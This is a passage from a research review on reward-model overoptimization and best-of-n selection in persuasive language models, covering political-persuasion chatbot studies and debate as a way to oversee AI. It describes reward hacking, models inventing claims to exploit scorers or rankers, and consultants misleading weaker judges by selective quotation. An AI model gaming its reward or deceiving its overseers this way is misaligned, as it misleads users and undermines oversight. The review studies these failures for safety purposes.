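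RL and best-of-n looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. RL began with a larger gap between predicted and real gains but peaked at a higher gold score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) had already reported a similar result with human raters. When the two methods reached the same average reward-model score, people found their summaries about equally good, although the RL model had moved farther from its starting point.

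This counts against treating best-of-n as inherently safe and RL as inherently unsafe. Both can overoptimize a reward model, and the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger n may make it easier to find outputs that exploit the model's errors. RL's particular danger is that it can optimize much further. The most heavily optimized model whose summaries Stiennon and colleagues printed had a KL divergence of 250, and best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ drafts to match it.

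### Overoptimized summaries

Stiennon and colleagues' experiment matters here because people judged the results. The task was to summarize Reddit posts in a sentence or two. The researchers trained models against one reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and asked paid raters to compare each model's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

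The summaries from the far end of that range are strange. One post's author wanted to learn gymnastics, and the model produced "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of posts about a landlord, a roommate and a job all use the same misspelt stock phrases, and many summaries end in "pls halp". The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist, but some of the drama looks invented. The human summary of one post described a girlfriend as secretive on social media, while the model's summary described her as "obsessively snooping".

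Another test from the same project suggests where the pleas for help came from. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the human summaries. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the version with the pointless question about two thirds of the time. Many posts elsewhere in the dataset do ask for advice, so a closing question probably went with good summaries there. That is a mild bias, and on ordinary summaries it would do little harm. Heavy optimization against a similar reward model may have turned it into a habit. (A larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, made the mistake only about a quarter of the time.)

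Most of these features are what this report calls scorer exploits, because they raised the predicted score but put people off. They are also very easy to spot. A residents' group that read its winning appeal before sending it would catch "pls halp" but might well miss an invented hospital study.

### Why the curve bends down

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical work on agents that are part of the world they act in, lists four mechanisms, and Gao and colleagues use the same four to interpret their curves.

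Regressional Goodhart is selection for luck. A proxy score is partly real value and partly noise, so the top scorer tends to have had lucky noise. If both parts are independent and normally distributed, the expected real gain is the predicted gain multiplied by

Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where X is the real value and Z is the noise. Suppose real differences between appeals account for two thirds of the variance in predicted scores. An appeal predicted to raise support by 9 points more than the average draft will then deliver 6 on average. That would explain the whole 3-point prediction gap in the residents' example without a single scorer exploit.

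Under this formula, though, expected real value always rises with the proxy score, so this simple kind of regressional Goodhart can make the curve less steep but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the output beyond the range where the proxy worked. Suppose that in the training data, appeals with three statistics moved more readers than appeals with one. The reward model might learn that more statistics are always better, and the highest-scoring appeal might then contain 25 of them, so that hardly anyone would finish reading it. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases.

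In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with success but doesn't cause it. For example, replies with links did better on ChangeMyView, perhaps because people who include links have usually done more research. If so, a model that adds links to an unresearched appeal would raise its predicted persuasiveness without making it more persuasive. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

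The remaining type, adversarial Goodhart, requires a model that actively manipulates its proxy. For instance, a model might work out that another language model ranks its appeals, and add a claim aimed at that ranker that independent tests had found this version the most persuasive. Gao and colleagues thought their models, which came from the GPT-3 series and had at most 6 billion parameters, were too weak for such strategies. They warned that their curves may no longer hold once models can manipulate their proxies this way. Today's models are far more capable, so the warning matters more now than in 2022.

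El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether overoptimization is merely useless or does harm depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal. If very large discrepancies are common enough, increasing the proxy can reduce the real value. The rare clincher in the last section is a milder case. It adds at most 3 points, so quality dipped only temporarily. An exploit without that limit could keep crowding out quality.

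### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct alignment methods train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model and no RL. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that performance still usually rises and then falls as a model moves farther from its starting point, even with no proxy to exploit. They tested three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on the Reddit summarization task, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven limits on how far a model could move. GPT-4 judged how often the summaries beat human-written ones. Most of the loosely constrained runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Only the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

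Their explanation is that the training data don't fully determine what the model should write. Suppose one resident prefers appeal A to appeal B, and another prefers B to A. The training objective then only requires the model to be equally likely to write A and B. A model that writes each half the time meets this requirement, but so does one that always writes appeal C, which nobody has read. Real datasets cover a tiny part of all possible messages, so training can shift probability onto many appeals like C.

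Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't show which of the two formulas describes it.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how closely a model's changed preferences among summaries tracked length. The link was stronger in smaller models and in models that had moved less from their starting point. They suggest that a model with little capacity or little room to move relies on simple features. If that holds for persuasion, a lightly trained model might first learn to write longer appeals and only later learn to argue better. A longer appeal can hold more reasons, so length isn't an exploit in itself, but the result is evidence against assuming that light training improves argument quality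 first.

### How many comparisons a reward model needs

A reward model trained on more human choices should withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues found that this was generally true, but they found no simple law relating the two. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxy reward models did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

Aouad and colleagues propose a law for the best gain that a reward model can support:

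gain ∝ √min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in its training data and K is the KL budget. Whichever of log M and K is smaller limits the gain. The reason for the logarithm is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in the researchers' mathematical model, a response that never appeared in a comparison is worth the average as far as anyone can tell. The best one can do is to find the best of the 2M, and the best of 2M normal draws lies only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. Real reward models do generalize to responses they haven't seen, so this argument motivates the law but can't establish it for them.

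The experimental design follows Gao and colleagues' at a larger scale. A gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied the choices, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. M ran from 600 to 300,000. The researchers drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n achieved at any n. A curve based on √log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in those peaks. When the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the choices, the curve explained about 95 to 96 percent. The results were similar when they reweighted the sampled responses to approximate ideal RL instead of using best-of-n.

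This is good evidence that returns to data diminish very fast, but weaker evidence for the square root, because plain log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better in some of the noisy tests. The researchers also found each peak using gold scores, which are unavailable in ordinary use, and they have not yet tested the law with human preferences or actual training. If the law holds, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent. A group that tests its appeals on a few thousand more residents shouldn't expect that to let it optimize much harder.

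### Smooth averages and sudden changes

All these curves bend gently, but the real score can also fall abruptly, so a careful group may not be able to rely on watching it and stopping when it levels off. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained RL agents in four simulated settings (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game) with nine slightly wrong rewards. As the agents became more capable, the true reward fell in five cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly.

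In one traffic task, the true aim was a short average commute, but the reward was high average speed. Smaller models let cars from a slip road merge by slightly slowing the others. Beyond a certain size, models stopped the merging cars altogether, which raised the average speed by letting the main road flow faster but left people stuck on the slip road. Nothing in the smaller models' results pointed to this change. In most of the settings, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated when models began exploiting the proxy, so a good correlation on ordinary behaviour is weak evidence that a proxy will hold up under stronger optimization.

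Pan and colleagues mostly varied the size of the model, which is a different kind of optimization strength from n or the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model, with less worrying results. The larger one gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more, and both peaked at almost the same KL. However, they compared only two sizes, and the scores are averages over many prompts.

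One of their examples shows how much the gold score can jump on a single prompt. The riddle was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which is right and had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a confused answer about a tornado that scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 picked an answer about a pothole that scored 0.55. Averaging over hundreds of questions would smooth out jumps like these, but the residents are sending only one appeal about one street.

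### From gold scores to changed minds

The pothole answer is wrong, yet it got a higher gold score than the sponge answer. This counts as a success in the experiment because the gold score is the truth there by definition. Gao and colleagues describe a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people really want, and name its absence from their experiment as the main limitation of their work.

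For persuasion, that missing part is the main worry. The curves measure the gap between a proxy and its target, not a message's character. If the target is belief change, they track only the 3 points by which the residents' reward model overestimated its appeal, and the 2 points that came from audience exploits count as real gains. Such a curve could climb to its peak while invented studies steadily replaced good reasons, and the peak would mark where the appeals stopped becoming more persuasive.

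In persuasion, the gold score would probably rise and then fall wherever a reward model stands in for real readers and optimization is strong enough. Learning anything about the messages' character would require a different curve, with measured belief change as the proxy and argument quality as the gold score. That curve might not fit either formula, since neither can produce the dip and recovery in the rare-clincher example.

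A larger reward model trained on more real conversations would be harder to exploit. The messages' actual persuasiveness would peak at a higher level of optimization, so optimizing harder would keep producing appeals that change minds. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues warned that someone could use human feedback to train a model to manipulate people's beliefs.

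## Best-of-n selection tested on people in political conversations

In a 2025 *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues directly tested light optimization pressure on people in British political conversations. They randomly assigned participants to chatbots with or without best-of-n, so they could measure how selection itself affected persuasion, the number of claims and their accuracy.

### How the experiments worked

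The researchers ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025 with adults from Prolific, an online panel. In total, 42,357 different people took part, and counting repeat participation brings the total to 76,977. Each person rated their agreement with a political position on a 0–100 scale, chatted with a language model for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

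The studies covered 707 issues, and the models received one of eight prompts at random. One prompt was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Another was to give plenty of facts and evidence, and others were to use strategies such as storytelling or appeals to the person's moral values.

The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations from the first study. It then selected each reply from 12 candidates in the second study and from 20 in the third.

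Best-of-12 selection adds 1.57 nats of divergence from the base model with each reply, so a seven-reply conversation can end up 11 nats away. Choosing the best of about 160,000 complete scripts would move it equally far. The experiment therefore tests repeated light selection, which is somewhat stronger than the residents' single choice among 12 appeals.

The study also tests conversation, which persuades more than a single message. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. The researchers did not test best-of-n on single messages, so the gains below may not carry over to formats such as leaflets.

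### What selection changed

The second study applied selection to two open-weight models from Meta, the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which the researchers had tuned for ordinary conversation. They also applied it to commercial models that had already been through their developers' own training.

| Model | Candidates per reply | Effect without selection (points) | Effect with selection (points) |
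|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 |

Across the two Llama models, best-of-n selection added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model gained 51 percent, enough to match the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A co-author quoted in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes this as fine-tuning very small models to match massive ones. That slightly overstates what the small model did, because fine-tuning it on persuasive conversations had almost no effect, and the gain came from having a version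 of GPT-4o rank its replies.

Commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average over a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' training makes a model's replies more consistent, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. This explanation fits how best-of-n works, since the expected gain is proportional to the spread of the candidates' scores.

The commercial models gained nothing measurable with 12 candidates and 0.80 points with 20, but this difference is weak evidence about the effect of n. Going from 12 to 20 draws should raise the expected best score by only about 15 percent, the two studies tested different sets of models, and the margins of error overlap. Neither study varied n while holding everything else fixed, so they measure the effect of selection at roughly one optimization strength and don't show how it changes as optimization gets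 stronger.

The researchers point out that all of these gains are probably lower bounds on what best-of-12 or best-of-20 selection could achieve, because the candidates for each reply all came from the same prompt. In a conversation randomly assigned to storytelling, the reward model could choose only among stories. The information prompt, which asked for facts and evidence, was 2.29 points more persuasive than the basic prompt, so a reward model that could choose across prompts would probably have picked fact-heavy replies much more often. That could also have reduced accuracy further. Claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate 78 percent of the time under other prompts and 62 percent of the time under the information prompt.

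### More claims, slightly less accurate

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract every checkable claim from the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of 198 messages, the automatic ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' ratings.

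Selection led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Before selection, about 71 percent of the smaller model's claims and 77 percent of the larger one's were accurate. The commercial models made 0.32 more claims in the third study, and their accuracy fell by 0.30 points, but neither change was statistically significant.

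The 2.22-point drop in accuracy is an average over all the claims, including those the model would have made without selection, so it can understate how inaccurate the added claims are. Suppose a conversation has five claims, about the average across the second study's prompts, and 75 percent of them are accurate. Selection raises the total to 6.15 and lowers the accurate share to 72.8 percent, so the person hears about 0.73 more accurate claims and 0.42 more inaccurate ones. If the original claims stayed the same, 37 percent of the added claims were inaccurate, compared with 25 percent of the originals.

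Added information appears to explain only a small part of the 2.32-point gain from selection. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the 1.15 extra claims explain about 0.35 points, or 15 percent of the gain. The additional inaccurate claims explain about 0.13 points, or roughly 5 percent.

These figures are rough, since the claims a reward model selects may be more persuasive than average. Another measure suggests a larger role for information. People who talked with the selected Llama replies agreed 3.28 points more strongly that they had learned a lot, and across prompts each such point was associated with 0.40 points of persuasion. That would account for 1.3 of the 2.32 points. However, people may report having learned a lot because they have just changed their minds.

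Whichever measure is better, a good part of the gain came from something other than the number of claims. The reward model might have picked replies that answered the person's actual objection, which would be an improvement in argument quality. It might equally have picked flattery or a more confident tone. Hackenburg and colleagues do not separate these possibilities, and they keep the conversation logs private to protect participants, so outsiders can't check by reading the selected replies.

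This result partly supports the claim that weak selection mostly rewards argument quality, because false claims accounted for far less than half of the gain. But accuracy is only one part of argument quality, and the researchers did not rate whether the claims were relevant to the conclusion or sufficient to support it.

### Imitating persuasive conversations

The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to train the Llama models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first study. Fine-tuning increased persuasion by 0.26 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It also added 0.42 claims per conversation and raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points. Adding selection to fine-tuning gave about the same gain as selection alone.

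This resembles rejection fine-tuning, except that the models were not imitating their own best drafts. More than half of the first study's persuasive conversations came from GPT-4o, which was accurate 85 percent of the time in the main comparison of models, compared with 74 percent for the larger Llama. The fine-tuned models may have become more accurate simply by imitating a more accurate model.

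Imitation may have failed to increase persuasion because how far someone moves in one conversation depends heavily on that person. Selecting the conversations with the largest shifts therefore selects persuadable people as well as persuasive chatbots, and imitating those conversations can't make a model's future audience more persuadable. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of conversations, including unpersuasive ones, is more likely to average out these differences between people. If this explanation is right, the comparison provides little evidence on whether imitation is generally a weaker form of optimization.

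Fine-tuning increased both the number of claims and their accuracy, so persuasive messages can make more claims without becoming less accurate, despite the trade-off in the rest of the data.

### Whether false claims persuade better

Accuracy could fall under selection for two reasons. False claims might be more persuasive than true ones, in which case the reward model would learn to score them higher. Or a model that makes more claims might run out of facts it can state reliably and add doubtful ones, so errors would increase with the number of claims. The second possibility is the kind of hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues describe.

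Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. The fabricating version was 0.73 points less persuasive, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.74 to 0.28. One might expect the opposite if lies made messages much more persuasive.

The test is weaker than it looks because the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, to 73 percent. Conversations under the information prompt averaged around nine claims, so this drop amounts to one more inaccurate claim in every four or five conversations. The confidence interval is therefore still consistent with each swap of a true claim for a false one adding about 1.2 points of persuasion, four times what an ordinary claim seems to add.

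The result is also hard to apply to best-of-n because the arm measured the average effect of the fabrications a model produced when told to fabricate, whereas a reward model picks the messages it scores highest. If one invented statistic in twenty is very persuasive and most of the others have little effect, the average effect will look small, but best-of-n will still select the persuasive one.

The other evidence is a regression across all the experimental conditions, which predicted opinion change from the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. With the total held fixed, inaccurate claims had a significant negative effect in two of the four datasets and no significant effect in the other two. In the third study, each accurate claim was associated with 0.31 more points of persuasion, and each inaccurate claim with about 0.01.

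The third study's results under the information prompt make the pattern easier to see.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 |

Grok-3 doesn't fit the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy that the first three rows of the table suggest. It made the most claims, got more than half of them wrong, and was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5. These models differ in many other ways, so the table can't show that inaccuracy made Grok-3 less persuasive, but Grok-3's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that falsehood is what persuades.

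The London School of Economics press release *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes a trade-off in which the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. But the study compared models, prompts and training methods, not individual arguments. Its data better fit the idea that persuasive systems make many claims, and that systems making many claims make more mistakes.

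The small fall in accuracy under selection was more likely a by-product than a result of the reward model scoring messages higher for being false.

### Pulling every lever at once

The paper's most quoted figures are for an AI built for maximal persuasion, which had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. It made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30.0 percent of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16.0 percent of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, but the number of accurate claims also rose, from about five to about 16.

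The researchers estimated the effect of such a system without building one. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of language model, prompt, personalization and post-training would persuade best, then reported how far people's opinions had moved in the 500 existing conversations it ranked highest. The estimate is useful for judging what a determined campaign could do, but it doesn't show the effect of heavier best-of-n, because most of these factors have nothing to do with n.

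Some of these other causes had larger effects on accuracy than selection did. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed how training changed between the two versions. The near-doubling of inaccuracy from the average conversation to the maximal one combines all these causes, so it can't be attributed to optimization strength alone.

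### Taking volume away

If much of a message's persuasive effect comes from the amount of information it contains, limiting that information should reduce the effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, while comparing AI with skilled people. They gave current commercial models the information prompt and did not use a reward model to select replies, so the study provides evidence about why such messages persuade, not about selection.

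The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. For the next study, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI then beat them by 4.1 points.

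The researchers then held the AI to an average of about 51 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by about 7.

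The cap changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The capped AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, whereas the reported gains from coaching imply that the debaters made only four or five. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have stayed ahead. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or were better at the parts of persuasion that don't involve checkable claims.

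Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion in this study, whereas the 2025 study found that inaccurate claims added little or nothing. Neither study found that false claims persuade better than true ones.

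People were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. So even if errors are only a by-product of making more claims, listeners don't filter them out, and any persuasion the errors produce counts as an audience exploit under the definition used here.

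### Whether volume is a good reason

A long list of true claims is harder to judge than one with false claims, because a longer list can be a better argument by the standard of true, relevant and sufficient reasons. If the residents show in their appeal that Saturday injuries are high, that a trial closure reduced them and that deliveries can move to the morning, they support their conclusion better than if they made only the first point. A reward model that scores the longer appeal higher would be rewarding argument quality, at least in part.

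The answer depends on why messages with more claims are more persuasive. In the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons, but they can't tell from their data which are right. Each claim may add a little persuasion. More claims may also make it likelier that one of them convinces a particular person. Or people may treat the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

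If each claim adds its own weight, volume is a good reason to the extent that the claims are true and relevant. If people are responding to the number of claims, volume is mostly an exploit, because 20 weak points would work about as well as 20 strong ones, although the existence of many independent arguments for a position is some evidence for it. A third possibility, that more claims raise the chance of including the right argument for a particular person, falls in between. A shopkeeper who changes her mind on hearing that deliveries can be moved has been given a reason that matters to her, but someone who gives way at the one claim he knows nothing about has not been given much of a reason.

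Some of the 2025 data count slightly against this middle explanation. If persuasion depended on finding the right argument for each person, telling the model about the person should help a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial views and, in some conditions, their demographics and politics, and this added only 0.43 points on average. But the models may have been bad at using the information.

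The AI's speed is another reason for suspicion, because a listener who gets 294 words at once, many times in a row, has little opportunity to check claims or think of a reply. If this is why volume persuades, the AI's effects should fade faster than those of slower human arguments, since opinions formed without much thought tend not to last as long. In the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. This is only mild evidence against that explanation, because so little of either effect was left to measure.

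A list of true and relevant claims can still be one-sided. A resident who hears 20 points in favour of closing the high street and none against should give them less weight, because a persuasive model would also have found 20 points for keeping it open if asked to. These experiments measured whether people changed their views, but not whether they changed them more than the evidence warranted.

An experiment could help answer the question by holding the number of claims fixed and varying how well they support the conclusion. If ten irrelevant facts about the high street changed residents' views nearly as much as ten relevant ones, the number of claims would explain most of the effect. If the irrelevant facts had almost no effect, a reward model that favours informative replies would be selecting for something much closer to good argument.

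## Selection with an opponent and without one

The chatbots in those political conversations had no opponent, and the residents' appeal has the same advantage if the shopkeepers never send their own. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) applied best-of-n to models arguing with an opponent and to models arguing alone. Selecting the most persuasive arguments helped judges find the truth when there was an opponent but misled them when there wasn't.

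### How the experiment worked

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words, and kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong answer to each question. Models that could read the story argued for an answer in front of a judge who could not read it.

In *debate*, two models defended opposite answers for three rounds, each writing without seeing the other's argument for that round. In *consultancy*, a single model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions. The purpose was to learn whether people or weaker models can supervise models that know more than they do.

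For each argument, the model wrote n versions, and GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge, without seeing the story or the correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge, so the selection score was close to the real target. The researchers varied n from 1 to 32 and used 16 in their main comparison. Choosing each of three arguments from 16 versions adds at most 5.5 nats, about half as much as best-of-12 adds over a political conversation with seven replies.

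### The same selection, opposite results

Judges with no story and no help were close to guessing. Both protocols improved on that, debate by much more.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5 percent of the questions correctly when it could read the story. The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgments by 21 people.

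To test the effect of stronger optimization, the researchers ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with different values of n and, in some cases, a round of criticism and revision. Each debater argued both sides of every question and received an Elo rating, as in chess. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and more persuasive debaters gained more from doing so. When copies of the same model then debated each other on new questions, judges were more accurate if the model had a high rating. A debater with an Elo lead of D points wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so an accuracy of 76 percent corresponds to a lead of about 200 points for the debater with the correct answer.

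In consultancy, a larger n helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one, and judges became less accurate. At n = 16, model judges were only 4 points more accurate than a coin flip.

The gains in persuasiveness from raising n shrank quickly. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-3.5 using best-of-4 won 62 percent of debates against its own single drafts. GPT-4-Turbo's best-of-16 won only 50.4 percent against its best-of-8, and best-of-32 brought no further gain, perhaps because those runs also sampled more randomly.

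The choice of model affected persuasiveness more than n did, so the tournament is partly a comparison of more and less capable models. But the two opposite trends remained among best-of-n versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 alone. There is less evidence on how optimization strength affects human judges. People were less accurate when weaker models debated, but no human experiment varied only n.

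### Why lone consultants misled more

Khan and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because of the consultants' earlier training. Training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers. Selection also let the models explore deceptive approaches.

There is also a simpler explanation that requires no special talent for deception. If a judge believes consultants with the right answer a share c of the time, and those with the wrong answer a share w of the time, the judge's accuracy is

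(c + 1 − w)/2.

Suppose c is 60 percent and w is 40 percent, which gives an accuracy of 60 percent. If selection then multiplies the odds of belief by seven for both kinds of consultant, c rises to 91 percent, w rises to 82 percent, and accuracy falls to 54 percent. Wrong consultants gain 42 points and right ones only 31, because the right ones were already closer to 100 percent.

The starting figures are made up, but the judge in the experiment was in a similar position. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time. At 90 percent agreement and 54 percent accuracy, it would believe right consultants 94 percent of the time and wrong ones 86 percent. Much of the fall may therefore come from the judge being too ready to agree.

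In a debate, equal gains in persuasiveness cancel out because the judge has to choose between the two sides. This explains why selection did no harm there, but accuracy also rose, so the side with the truth must have gained more. One likely reason is that it had better evidence to find. Stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations from the story than weaker ones did, and made quotations up less often.

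### What an opponent does to a false argument

An opponent can also make a false argument less profitable. In the earlier rare-exploit example, the invented hospital study added 3 points to an appeal's score. Suppose the shopkeepers reply to every draft, expose the study 60 percent of the time, and exposure costs the appeal 2 points. The study is then worth

0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0

points on average. If the group ranks its drafts by their average score after many possible replies, the study stays in 1 percent of winning appeals however many drafts the group writes. Without an opponent, it was in 49 percent of winners at n = 100. Scoring each draft after a single reply would protect less well, because some drafts would get lucky and escape exposure.

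Khan and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this mechanism cleanly. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the candidate arguments for a round, the opponent's argument for that round was a placeholder saying that the opponent's answer was best. GPT-4-Turbo saw the opponent's real arguments only in the transcript of earlier rounds. The opponent may therefore have influenced the judge's final decision more than it influenced which arguments were selected.

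The research group Arcadia Alignment came closer to a direct test in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions to coding problems, logic puzzles and formal proofs, and weaker models judged them. Without a critic, using best-of-20 selection on the coding problems instead of a single solution made the chosen solutions more convincing but less often correct. When the judge read a critique of each solution before scoring it, selection raised accuracy instead. An ordinary critique worked about as well as one chosen by best-of-10. On the logic puzzles, however, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. The main experiments covered only 28 questions.

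An opponent may help the judge even without rebutting anything. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by adding the parts of a debate one at a time, again with stories that the judge could not read. Judges who heard one consultant were right 68 percent of the time. Averaging the verdicts from two separate consultants, one for each answer, raised accuracy to 72 percent. Showing the judge both consultants' arguments together raised it to 75 percent, and a full debate, in which the two sides could respond to each other, raised it to 77 percent. Judges were as accurate after one-round debates, which gave neither side a chance to respond, as after two-round debates.

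Most of the benefit there came from hearing the other side's evidence. If the high street is similar, a separate leaflet from the shopkeepers would protect residents almost as well as a point-by-point reply.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) likewise found that, for code and logic problems, one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds added nothing measurable. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize its objections instead of checking them. An opponent who knows no more than the audience may therefore offer little protection.

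### The conditions that favoured the truth

Several features of Khan and colleagues' set-up made lying harder than it would be in most political arguments. The most important was a tool that checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified. When the researchers removed quotations and let the models argue freely, model judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy. When they allowed only quotations, accuracy was much higher than with quotations and arguments together. The judge also needed strict instructions, because it trusted unverified quotations as much as verified ones under the first prompts. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a tool, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right.

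Verifying quotations didn't stop consultants from choosing them selectively. In 74 percent of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Often the consultant had quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and left out those that refuted it. The true story of one injured child in the residents' appeal is the same exploit. In a debate, an opponent can supply the missing passages. Human judges most often got debates wrong because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

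Word limits also kept the models from winning through length. GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so the researchers allowed debaters up to 150 words per argument and lone consultants up to 300, which gave the judge the same total amount of text. The political chatbots had no word limits.

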